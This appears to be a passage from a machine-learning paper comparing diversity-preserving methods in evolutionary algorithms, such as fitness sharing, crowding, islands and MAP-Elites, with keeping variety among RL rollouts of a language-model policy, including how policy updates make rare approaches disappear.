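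Individuals in an evolutionary algorithm are complete solutions, usually of the same form, while prefixes are unfinished and can differ in length. The text-based distance between two prefixes may be large simply because one is longer, and the longer one's score is based on more evidence. LATR avoids part of this problem by comparing stretches of equal length.

A rollout also lasts too few generations for most of the theorems to apply. On TwoMax, the time bounds for sharing and crowding grow with μn log n, which for eight strings of 100 bits is about 3,700 steps before any constant factor. PATR has at most three rounds of scoring. Fitness sharing can start with all strings on one slope and gradually push some back down and up the other side. Prefixes can't move back like this, because the policy only adds text. Methods that keep lines of descent separate from the start, such as crowding and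 islands, are therefore easier to transfer to rollouts than methods that restore variety later.

The largest difference is that training changes the mutation operator. On TwoMax, each bit flips with probability 1/n throughout the search. In RL, the policy produces the continuations, and every update changes their probabilities. An approach with a probability of 5% appears in 34% of groups of eight independent rollouts. If updates lower its probability to 0.5%, it appears in only 4% of groups, so protecting it within a group rarely helps.

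On the other hand, an approach lost in one group isn't gone for good, because the next group starts again from the policy. MAP-Elites archives its solutions, whereas RL usually discards a group after the update, so the policy is the only record of an approach. A training system could store rare correct solutions and use their openings as starting points later. Those rollouts would not come from the policy alone, so they would need the same importance weighting as the rollouts to which Agrawal and colleagues added hints.
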